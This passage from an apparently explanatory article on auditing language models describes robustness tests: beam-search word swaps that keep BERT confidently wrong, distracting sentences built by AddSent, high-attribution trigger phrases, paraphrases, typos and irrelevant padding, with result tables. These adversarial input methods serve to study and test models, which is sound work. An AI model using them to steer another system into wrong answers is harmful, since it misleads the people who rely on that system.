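with the passage unchanged. It works as follows:

1. Swap one entity or word in the question, trying up to 256 randomly chosen substitutes.
2. Run the model on each new question, and stop if any of them satisfies the condition.
3. Otherwise, keep the five questions that give ŷ the highest probability, and make another swap in each.
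4. Give up after six rounds.

This is the beam search that Feng and colleagues used for deletion. It needs at most 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 runs of the model per question.

In one example passage, the Spanish capture Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, BERT answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. When the search replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability rose to 99%.

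The condition misses some obvious failures. It would have excluded the Oppenheimer question if the probability had slipped from 98% to 97%, even though BERT would still have been confidently wrong. But the search looks for the worst case among thousands of questions, so its success rate is much higher than the chance that a single random swap would succeed.

### Error rates and vulnerable questions

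The undersensitivity error rate is the share of test questions for which the search succeeds, excluding questions on which the model abstained from the start. The table gives the rates for the largest searches. NewsQA is a dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions about news stories. RoBERTa is a later model based on BERT.

| Model | Dataset | Words replaced | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
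| BERT (large) | SQuAD 2.0 | Named entities | 54.7% |
| BERT (large) | SQuAD 2.0 | Same part of speech | up to 95% |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD 2.0 | Named entities | 34.5% |
| BERT (base) | NewsQA | Named entities | 37.3% |

With one round and 32 substitutes, the failure rate for entities on SQuAD 2.0 was already 34%. The failures must be concentrated in certain questions. If all questions were equally vulnerable and the swaps were independent, a 34% rate would imply a 1.3% chance of success per swap, and 256 substitutes would give a rate of 96%. The actual rate with 256 substitutes was only 54.7%, even with six rounds.

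Welbl and colleagues compared the vulnerable questions, where the search succeeded, with the rest. BERT was less sure of its original answers to the vulnerable questions, with an average probability of 72.9% against 83.8%. It was also less accurate on them, with an exact match of 56.4% against 73.0% for the whole dataset. The success condition explains part of the link with confidence, because a probability of 99.9% can hardly rise any further. Vulnerable questions were also slightly longer (12.3 tokens against 11.1), perhaps because longer questions give the search more words to replace.

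"What" questions were less often vulnerable than other types, making up 42.1% of the vulnerable group and 56.4% of the rest. Welbl and colleagues suggest that a "where" question lets a model look for any place in the passage, whereas "what" barely narrows down the type of answer, so the model has to use more of the question. Questions that named countries, cities or states were particularly vulnerable, possibly because such names have similar embeddings.

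BERT and RoBERTa tended to fail on the same questions. When the search succeeded against RoBERTa, it also succeeded against BERT 90.7% of the time. The altered questions transferred less well, and only 17.5% of those found with RoBERTa also met the condition for BERT. An auditor can therefore reuse a list of vulnerable questions for a second model, but should search for new replacement words.

Training on unanswerable questions appears to reduce undersensitivity. With the small search, the error rate was 70% for a model trained on the first version of SQuAD, about twice the rate for one trained on SQuAD 2.0. The comparison is imperfect because the first model had no way to abstain. Further training on altered questions reduces the rate again, but not to zero.

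### Correcting for faulty replacements

Replacing a word can leave the question's correct answer unchanged or make the question nonsensical. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind to measure how often this happens.

| Result of the replacement | Named entities | Same part of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: a different answer or none | 84% | 51% |
| Same right answer | 5% | 15% |
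| Incoherent meaning | 5% | 24% |
| Syntax error | 6% | 10% |

One valid attack replaced the United States with Tuvalu in a question about when the country withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord. An invalid one changed "annual" to "every year" in a question about carriage fees.

Multiplying each error rate by the share of attacks that were valid gives 0.547 × 0.84 = 46% for entities and 0.95 × 0.51 = 48% for parts of speech. Most of the gap in error rates therefore came from faulty questions. With only 100 attacks in each sample, the uncertainty ranges are about 42% to 50% for entities and 39% to 58% for parts of speech, so there is no good evidence that either method finds more real failures.

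These estimates assume that the inspected attacks are typical of all successful attacks, that the inspectors judged them correctly, and that a question with a faulty attack has no valid one. The last assumption makes the estimates too low, because the search stopped at its first success and Welbl and colleagues often found several successful replacements for the same question.

Whether to count incoherent questions as failures is debatable. "Who built the monks?" has no answer in the passage, so a model that can abstain should do so. Counting such questions raises the failure rates to 49% for entities and 71% for parts of speech. The lower figures, which exclude them, are safer for an audit because nobody can dismiss the failures as reactions to nonsense.

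The method needs only the probability of the answer, not attributions or gradients. Attributions could still reduce the computation by indicating which words to replace first. If a company's interface doesn't return probabilities, the auditor can record whether the answer stays the same. Replacing named entities is better when people have to check the results, because fewer of the questions will be faulty.

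### Changed numbers and names in current language models

As in the deletion tests, a language model may keep its old answer because it has memorized the problem, not because it ignores the changed word. BERT didn't need to recall its answer, since "San Mateo" was in the passage, but memorization is a more likely cause with well-known problems. Testing on invented material helps separate the two causes, because a model that ignores words should still fail on it.

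In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed one number in school arithmetic problems. They tested three DeepSeek-R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using only problems that each model could solve without writing out its reasoning. In English, the models gave the original answer to 27–32% of the changed problems when they had to answer immediately, and to 16–25% when they could reason first.

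These rates overestimate undersensitivity for two reasons. About 10% of the changes didn't affect the correct answer, so even a perfect model would have repeated the old answer there. Each model also had ten attempts per problem, and repeating the old answer once was enough to count. Reasoning lowered the rate in all three models, which suggests that they could use the new number but often didn't when they had to answer immediately.

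The smallest model had its highest rate, 52%, in Swahili. If memory were the main cause, we might expect a higher rate in English, because the problems circulate mostly in English. But the model could solve fewer Swahili problems without reasoning, and it may have memorised the ones it did solve. We cannot tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a larger change in *ReverseMath*. They hid one number in a problem, added the original answer as a known fact, and asked for the hidden number. If a problem asks for the total cost of five pens at 2 dollars each, the reversed version gives the total of 10 dollars and asks for the number of pens. Twenty open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters gave the original answer to the reversed problems only 2.9% of the time on MATH-500 (2021) and 0.2% of the time on AgentCoMa (2026).

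The lower rate on newer problems fits the memory explanation, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and subject. A model may also copy the old answer from the reversed problem, which states it. The rate reached 5.7% when the researchers kept the original question and added the new one, perhaps because models copied the old answer or confused the two questions. In one case, a model correctly calculated −1, rejected it because a number of feet cannot be negative, and made up a further step to get the original answer of 20.

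Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, replaced names as well as numbers. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, with 12 questions each, and made ten fictitious versions of every article. They replaced people, places, dates and quantities in both the passage and the questions, following rules that kept the text consistent. For example, if a passage reported fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. The right answer to every new question was therefore known.

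All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions whose answers had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points on these questions, and from 95.7% to 92.3% on the whole benchmark. Familiar names evidently helped the models reason, but the models rarely answered from memory instead of from the passage. When a model got a fictitious reasoning question wrong, it gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, depending on the model.

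This result shows why an auditor should record what the wrong answers are as well as how many there are. A wrong answer shows undersensitivity only if it repeats the answer the model gave before the replacement. Accuracy also falls when the model gives a new wrong answer, but in that case the model has reacted to the edit and then made a mistake.

Changing only some of the names was harder for the models than changing all of them. In the three models whose results Tighidet and colleagues describe in most detail, accuracy fell until about half the names and numbers were fictitious and then partly recovered. A half-changed passage contradicts what the model learned in training about the remaining real names, so it is a tougher test of whether the model follows the text.

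### Negated prompts after model editing

Model editing changes a small part of a language model's parameters to replace one fact with another. It gives auditors an unusually clear test of memory because the researchers chose the answer the model is meant to remember. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with nine methods. For example, they changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They then tested the edited models with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the edit had taught the model the new fact, it should complete this sentence with any language except English.

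The table gives the percentage of prompts that the models completed with the new fact. Each range covers the editing methods tested.

| Dataset | Llama, normal prompt | Llama, negated prompt | Qwen, normal prompt | Qwen, negated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 95.6–98.4 | 66.9–76.7 | 65.0–93.5 | 52.2–74.5 |
| ZsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 83.0–88.6 | 62.8–96.5 | 53.2–89.4 |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 52.4–64.9 | 38.2–72.4 | 25.7–54.4 |
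| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.1–78.3 | 4.2–8.2 | 6.4–61.6 | 2.2–14.8 |

On three of the datasets, the word "not" made surprisingly little difference, probably because these methods alter the model's internal representation of the subject's name so that it leads to the new answer. The model then answers "English" when it sees the name "Darrieux", almost regardless of the words that follow.

The paper's conclusion that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong, because negated prompts rarely produced the new fact on Wiki-Counterfact. However, the reverse test did reveal a problem on this dataset. After an edit stating that a fact was *not* true, Llama responded to normal prompts by stating the fact as true in 34.2% to 55.8% of cases.

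An auditor who repeats this test should also give the negated prompts to the unedited model. If that model completes "is not" with "French", it was ignoring the negation before the edit. Complete questions are also better prompts, because a sentence that breaks off after "not" has many acceptable endings and only one that is clearly wrong.

### False and missing premises

The Oppenheimer question has a false premise, because it assumes that the Spanish attack led to Oppenheimer's renaming. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) suggests that a model which answers such a question is really answering a different one. This fits BERT's error, since "San Mateo" is the right answer to the question about Fort Caroline. The paper also distinguishes false premises from underspecified questions, which lack a detail that the answer depends on.

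Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, built a benchmark of 274 underspecified problems. They removed or blurred a condition that the solution needed, then rewrote the text so that it still looked complete. Their score is highest when a model asks for the missing fact, lower when it gives a formula with an unknown in it, lower still when it abstains, and lowest when it bases its answer on an invented value.

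They then trained Qwen3 models on complete problems, rewarding them only for correct final answers. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ordinary arithmetic from 83.7% to 93.9%, but lowered its score on the underspecified problems from 22.8 to 8.7. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on the underspecified problems fell from 29.2 to 5.3. Training can thus improve ordinary accuracy while making a model worse at noticing that a question has no answer. As with DrQA, nothing in the training penalised confident answers to unanswerable questions.

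Multiple-choice questions allow a similar test. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) replaced the correct option in questions about Arctic science with a wrong one, so the right response was to abstain. All eight models tested abstained more often, but the largest increases were only 11.1 percentage points for ChatGPT Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1. The increases in the other six models were not statistically significant.

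The models differed far more in how often they abstained when the correct option was present. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of these questions, and the Claude models on 36.1% to 48.5%. A high abstention rate after the replacement may therefore reflect general caution rather than a reaction to the missing answer, so the auditor should compare it with the rate before the replacement.

A small change is not conclusive either, because a model that couldn't answer the original question can't detect that the correct option is gone. Testing each model only on questions it answers correctly in repeated trials would be fairer. The model also can't repeat its original answer once that option is gone, so this test measures whether it can detect an unanswerable question, which is related to undersensitivity but not the same.

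Auditors should also keep a separate count of responses that deny the premise, and check whether each denial is correct. "Oppenheimer was never renamed" is an excellent response to the altered question about Fort Caroline. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), such denials made up 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions when the models could not look anything up, and 13.8% when they received documents from a single search. Many of these questions were unanswerable only because the facts appeared after the cut-off for the available documents, so a model that denied the premise could be denying something true.

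### Altered puzzles

Famous puzzles are the best place to look for memorised answers, because they appear with their solutions on many websites. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is called Friday. Replacing the second "Friday" with "Monday" removes the puzzle, since Monday is three days after Friday.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made trivial versions of 97 well-known puzzles in this way. All the models tested did much better on the originals. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same pattern with 25 puzzles and 149 variants. The eleven models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between October 2024 and May 2025, were nearly perfect on the originals but often gave the standard solution when it no longer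 applied. The researchers reworded any variant for which a model found an unintended but valid answer, so ambiguity probably explains little of the result.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and compared them with people. They removed the trick from 30 riddles by changing a few words, then gave the originals and the altered versions to nine models, ten times each. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. The 100 people, who each saw six riddles, averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. The table shows five of the models, with the share of the original riddles each could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

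| Model | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |

Memorisation clearly played a part. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered 86% of the altered ones correctly, so memorising a riddle doesn't always prevent a model from solving the altered version. Qwen3.5 could reproduce almost none of the riddles and still failed on half of the altered versions. It may have memorised the solutions without the exact wording, or the style of a riddle may have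 been enough to make it treat the question as a trick.

The researchers classed 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles as attempts to find a trick. These attempts made up about 45% of all responses to the altered riddles, but that figure is not the rate of undersensitivity, because some of the tricks may have been new. The wording of some altered riddles also encourages readers to look for a trick. In one, a boat is full of people, there is more than one person on board, and the question is how that is possible. Most people still gave the plain answer to such questions, so the wording can't fully explain the models' errors.

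All nine models ran without extended reasoning and were prompted to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Reasoning reduced the number of repeated answers in the arithmetic tests, so they might well do better on riddles with it enabled. An auditor should test a model in the mode it will use in practice.

To test whether familiar wording causes the error, the auditor can also move the altered puzzle to a new setting, as *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* did with its trivial versions. For example, the cowboy could become a ship that docks on Friday, spends three days in port and sails on Monday. If a model explains the ship's timetable correctly but says that the cowboy's horse is called Friday, it can do the reasoning, and its error comes from the old riddle.

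## Testing oversensitivity with edits that keep the answer the same

The question "in not many words, what color is the bus?" has the same answer as "what color is the bus?" Tests for oversensitivity add, delete or rearrange material that should not matter, and count how often the model's answer changes. The auditor has to be sure that the edit does not change the correct answer, which is the reverse of the difficulty in the replacement tests.

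### Building phrases from high-attribution words

A generic word with a high attribution, such as "many", is a useful clue to oversensitivity because it may change the answer wherever it appears. Mudrakarta and colleagues collected the generic words that most often had high attributions in their image network and wrote short content-free phrases containing them. They put each phrase in front of every question and measured accuracy. As a control, they did the same with phrases made of low-attribution words.

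| Phrase before the question | Type | Accuracy of the image network |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.1% |
| in not a lot of words | High attribution | 35.5% |
| in not many words | High attribution | 32.5% |
| what is the answer to | High attribution | 31.7% |
| All three together | High attribution | 19% |
| answer this | Control | 55.7% |
| tell me | Control | 51.3% |
| answer this for me | Control | 49.8% |
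| All three together | Control | 46.9% |

"Together" means that a question counts as wrong if any of the phrases breaks it. This figure can only fall as the auditor adds phrases, so the results for single phrases are easier to interpret. Each high-attribution phrase alone lowered the network's accuracy at least three quarters of the way to the roughly 27% it scored with no question at all.

But three hand-picked phrases are a weak control. The high-attribution phrases are longer on average, and two of them contain "not". Length alone doesn't explain the gap, since "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words and differ by 17 points. A stronger test would fill one template, such as "in ... words", with dozens of different words and check whether accuracy falls as the attribution of the added word rises.

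For Neural Programmer, the researchers looked for words that wrongly triggered an operation. The word "not", for example, triggered "next", "last" and "min". They tried each phrase before and after the question.

| Phrase | Type | Accuracy, phrase before | Accuracy, phrase after |
|---|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | High attribution | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| in not many words | High attribution | 15.6% | 11.2% |
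| if its all the same | High attribution | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| one way or another | High attribution | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| please answer | Control | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| do you know | Control | 31.2% | 29.5% |

The four high-attribution phrases together cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while the two control phrases together cut it to 27.1%. Four phrases have more chances than two to cause a wrong answer, but two of the four, "in not a lot of words" and "if its all the same", together cut accuracy to 5.6%. Every phrase lowered accuracy more after the question than before it, so an auditor should try both positions. Auditors of essay scorers similarly look for trigger words that shift marks.

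### Deleting stop words

Removing generic words can also make a model answer wrongly. For the question "what ethnicity is at the top?", Neural Programmer selected the operation "next" because of the word "at", and it gave a wrong answer when that word was removed. People often leave out such words when they type a search, and might enter just "top ethnicity".

Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted a list of these stop words from the questions that the network had answered correctly, and its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.5%, a loss of about 15% of its right answers. They chose the list by hand because standard lists include words like "after", which matters in a question about who ranked right after Turkey. Their list still contains "only" and "draw", and a draw is a result in many sports tables, so a few of the changed answers may have been reasonable reactions to a changed question.

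### Image questions from blind users

*Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) repeated the phrase test on VizWiz, a dataset of blind people's photographs and their questions about them. Many of the photographs are unsuitable, so "unanswerable" is often the right response. Halbe computed attributions with a different network on a larger dataset, then tried the resulting phrases on Pythia, the winner of the 2018 VizWiz competition.

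Putting "in not many words" in front of the question lowered Pythia's accuracy from 53% to 42.3%, and adding "what is the answer to" after that phrase lowered it to 38.2%. The share of questions Pythia labeled unanswerable rose from 58% to 97%. Phrases chosen using one network's attributions therefore lowered another network's accuracy. But "answer this for me", a control phrase in the 2018 test, also lowered Pythia's accuracy, to 46.3%. Halbe had no low-attribution phrases for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether the words chosen using attributions were especially harmful or any extra words would have had much the same effect.

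For a blind user, "unanswerable" is safer than a wrong answer but no more helpful. Pythia's tendency to give this response also makes its undersensitivity results harder to interpret. When Halbe replaced words so that the question's meaning changed, Pythia mostly switched to "unanswerable", which Halbe took as a sign of robustness. But Pythia made the same switch in response to harmless phrases, so it may have been reacting to unfamiliar wording in both cases, a possibility the replacement test alone would not have revealed.

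### A right answer that depends on row order

Harmless edits can also reveal when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. When Mudrakarta and colleagues asked "which nation earned the most gold medals?", Neural Programmer picked the first row and was right only because of the table's order. There were already signs of this fault in the attributions. The word "most" counted against the operation "first", with a score of −0.62, but "gold" and the column-matching input outweighed it.

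Shuffling the rows doesn't change the right answer, but with ten nations in random order this program would be right only one time in ten.

To measure how often the network depended on such patterns, the researchers ran it on the perturbed tables that Pasupat and Liang described in 2016. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%, a net loss of almost a third of the right answers. Training on perturbed tables may reduce the problem. To isolate the effect of row order, an auditor should shuffle the rows, change nothing else, and leave out questions about which entry comes next in the table.

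### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang edited the passage and left the question alone. Their main method, AddSent, creates a sentence that looks like an answer to the question but is about something else:

1. Replace nouns and adjectives in the question with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign television.
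2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five paid workers correct the grammar, and three more reject any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

The method adds each remaining sentence in turn to the end of the passage and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In 96.6% of the errors that four of these models made, the wrong answer came from the added sentence.

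Jia and Liang also gave the altered passages to people, whose F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of that drop comes from choosing the worst of up to five versions, because each version gives people another chance to make an ordinary mistake. With one approved sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, while the four models averaged about 43, down from 75.7 on the original passages. The human results show that the edit was close to harmless, but few later studies include a human test.

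These errors count as oversensitivity, although Jia and Liang attributed them to overstability, arguing that the models did not respond to the words that differ, such as "NBC" and "foreign". Some of their results support this explanation. Short questions were less affected, presumably because changing one word of a short question leaves it few words in common with the added sentence. Of the questions that one model still answered correctly, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it now got wrong.

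AddCommon, another of their methods, searches for ten common English words that mislead the model, without deliberately taking any from the question. It lowered the average F1 of the four models to 46.1. The added words contain no altered version of the question for the model to mistake for the real one, so overstability can't be the only cause of the errors. Some of them look like plain oversensitivity to extra text.

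### Predicting which sentences will mislead

Mudrakarta and colleagues used attributions to predict which distracting sentences would change a model's answer. They analysed 1,000 pairs of a question and an added sentence, using only questions that QANet answered correctly without the sentence. The attack succeeded in 37% of cases when the sentence lacked a noun or adjective that had a high attribution in the question, and in 60% otherwise. In a question about where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, "Australia" had a high attribution. Adding a sentence about a rank in New Zealand did not change the answer, but adding a similar one that mentioned Australia did.

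Since 508 attacks succeeded overall, the two groups must have had roughly 400 and 600 cases, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But a sentence that lacks one important word probably also shares fewer words with the question in general. The researchers could have checked this by comparing sentences that lacked a high-attribution noun with sentences that lacked a low-attribution one.

They also list five failed attacks that succeeded after they restored an important word. For example, when the question was who was Count of Melfi, a sentence about the mayor of Bracco did not mislead QANet, but the same sentence did after they changed "Bracco" to "Melfi". In three of the five attacks, they also moved the sentence to the front of the passage, which may have helped.

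### Paraphrase rules

Real questions rarely contain a phrase like "in not many words", but people naturally word the same question in different ways. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) summarises a method, published in 2018 by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, that turns single paraphrase failures into general rules. For each input that the model gets right, a program generates paraphrases until one changes the prediction or they differ too much from the original. The program then extracts candidate rules, such as changing "what" to "which" before a noun, from the paraphrases that changed a prediction. It discards rules that alter the meaning and selects a small set that changes many predictions with little overlap. A person then decides which of these rules reveal real bugs.

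Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on questions about passages and images and on sentiment analysis. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), their rules changed predictions more often than rules written by experts. Rules are easier to check than thousands of paraphrases, although a rule that preserves the meaning of most questions may change the meaning of a few.

### Reworded questions and current language models

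*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They kept a paraphrase only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that it asked for exactly the same information and a second model found that the paraphrase and the original implied each other. People then checked about 1,250 pairs, with 92% to 98% agreement depending on the dataset.

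The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. The third column uses the most common result across all wordings of a question. The fourth gives the share of questions for which this most common result differs from the result for the original wording, and the last gives the share of questions with at least two different results.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common result | Original differs from most common | Any disagreement |
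|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, the result changed for 13.9% of the questions, but accuracy changed by only 0.1 points because gains and losses cancelled out. Some of the changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt, which does not affect accuracy. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent.

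Faulty paraphrases affect the last column most. If each paraphrase had a 5% chance of changing the meaning and each question had five paraphrases, about 23% of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. The comparison with the most common result is less affected, because one faulty paraphrase rarely changes which result is most common.

Image models show the same pattern. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four systems that answer questions about tissue slides changed 8% to 23% of their answers after a paraphrase, with no detectable change in accuracy. Stable average accuracy would be little help to a pathologist who reworded a question and got a different answer.

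### Typos and other surface edits

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of edit that keep the answer the same, using six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level edits include typos, extra spaces and deleted stop words. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt. Other edits add text, such as personas and emotional phrases. Each figure is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the edit of that kind that lowered accuracy the most.

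| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures describe the worst edit in each group, so a typical edit does less harm. The small losses from paraphrasing, however, may understate the harm. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may standardise the wording and so make the questions easier.

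They also divided the variation in correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. The second part is zero if a model gets each question either right in every version or wrong in every version. It was more than a quarter of the total for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. They ran each version only once, so this part includes some random variation unrelated to the edits.

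Whether an edit counts as harmless depends on the criterion. Romanou and colleagues checked whether edits kept the expected answer and the information needed to reach it, and 99.8% of the checked cases passed. A language model judged most of them, and three experts also labelled samples of the riskiest edits. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) had a language model judge whether two texts meant the same, and only 74% of word-level edits passed. The first criterion is the right one for an audit because it matches the definition of a meaning-preserving edit.

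Judgements by language models still need spot checks. The language model that Tran used as a judge accepted a rewrite that turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". Tran also found that swapping easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers but left accuracy almost the same.

In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) increased the number of typos in three steps, and GPT-5.2's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 85.7% to 84.9%, 83.9% and 80.8%. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), frequent keyboard typos in French lowered six models' scores by 0.9 to 4.0 points. These losses are modest, given that people would also find the text harder to read.

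Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect when a program rewrote the questions in the style of beginners in English. GPT-5.2's score fell by 12 to 17 points, to between 68.8% and 73.7%, depending on the imagined writer's first language. Liu and colleagues assumed without checking that the rewriting kept the meaning. Beginners' grammar can easily lose a tense or a condition that the answer depends on, so the fall may not all be due to oversensitivity.

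### Irrelevant text before the question

Nobody needs to check whether a string of made-up words changes a question's meaning. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions. Let Δᵢ be the resulting change in a model's chance of answering question i correctly. Their measure of instability is the average size of the change over all N questions:

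instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|.

If one question becomes 20 points more likely to get a right answer and another 20 points less likely, the average change is zero but the instability is 20 points. Another measure is the average fall among the worst-affected tenth of questions. The table gives results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for models that answered without extended reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Instability | Average fall in the worst tenth |
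|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Random variation would produce some instability even if the added text had no effect. Zhang and colleagues ran each question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, its accuracy in two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance. They estimated this noise from the runs without added text and subtracted it from both measures. An auditor who runs each version only once can't tell whether a changed answer is due to the edit or to chance.

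The affected questions differed between models, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, so a list of fragile questions from one current model is of little use for testing another. BERT and RoBERTa, by contrast, tended to share their undersensitive questions. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the fall in the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4, but did not eliminate either.

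### Irrelevant text that looks relevant

Adding random words to a problem barely changes average accuracy, but adding a passage that seems to belong there can lower it substantially. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and added to each an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, that left the answer unchanged. Across 38 models, the passage lowered the chance of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points. Performance fell for 37 of the models, by as much as 27.3 points. The models also rated the problems as easier when the passage was included.

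These problems are private, and Akimitsu reports no test of whether the passages mislead economists too. Without such a test, it is hard to tell how much of the loss is a fault of the models and how much any reader would share. A comparison with people, like Jia and Liang's, would help.

Other experiments suggest that resemblance to the question matters. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as distracting text became more similar to the question. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), similar distractors did harm when they suggested a rival rule or operation, but not when the names in the question made clear which facts to use. The framing of the text can matter too. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), image models usually changed more answers when the prompt presented an irrelevant text as possibly related to the picture.

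Akimitsu found that models which reason by default lost as much accuracy as models that cannot reason, which seems to contradict the finding that reasoning helps with pseudo-words. The two results may differ because they involve different kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 reasoned at length, its calculation errors largely disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. A passage that looks relevant can cause those mistakes by misleading the model about what kind of problem it faces before it starts calculating.

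## Reducing both failures by retraining

A developer whose model fails these tests can train it further on the kinds of edits that exposed the failure. Most of the methods add a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = loss on ordinary questions + λ × loss on edited questions.

The number λ sets the weight of the edited questions. The methods differ in how they edit the questions and in which response they reward.

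### Rewarding uncertainty about shortened questions

Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on every training question, then trained their models further to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃)).

The sum over ordinary questions x rewards a high probability for the right answer y. The sum over shortened questions x̃ rewards entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. With four possible answers, an even spread has an entropy of 1.39, while putting 97% on one answer and 1% on each of the others gives 0.17.

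| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean shortened length before | Mean shortened length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 | 78.03 | 2.27 words | 4.97 words |
| Image questions | 61.61 | 61.54 | 2.30 words | 2.87 words |
| SNLI | 85.71 | 85.72 | 1.50 words | 2.20 words |

After retraining, the question about Astor's money shrank only to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did", and DrQA's confidence in its answer was 0.52, down from 0.91. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. Training on randomly shortened questions of the same length did not help, so it mattered which words were deleted.

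The improvement was partial. People's F1 on the shortened SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61, well below their 80.58 on the full questions, so DrQA still kept its answer after the question had lost words that people needed. The shortened image questions became longer, but their words were no better chosen, since people preferred the model's deletions to random ones 61.88% of the time, compared with 61.60% before retraining.

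### Labelling altered questions unanswerable

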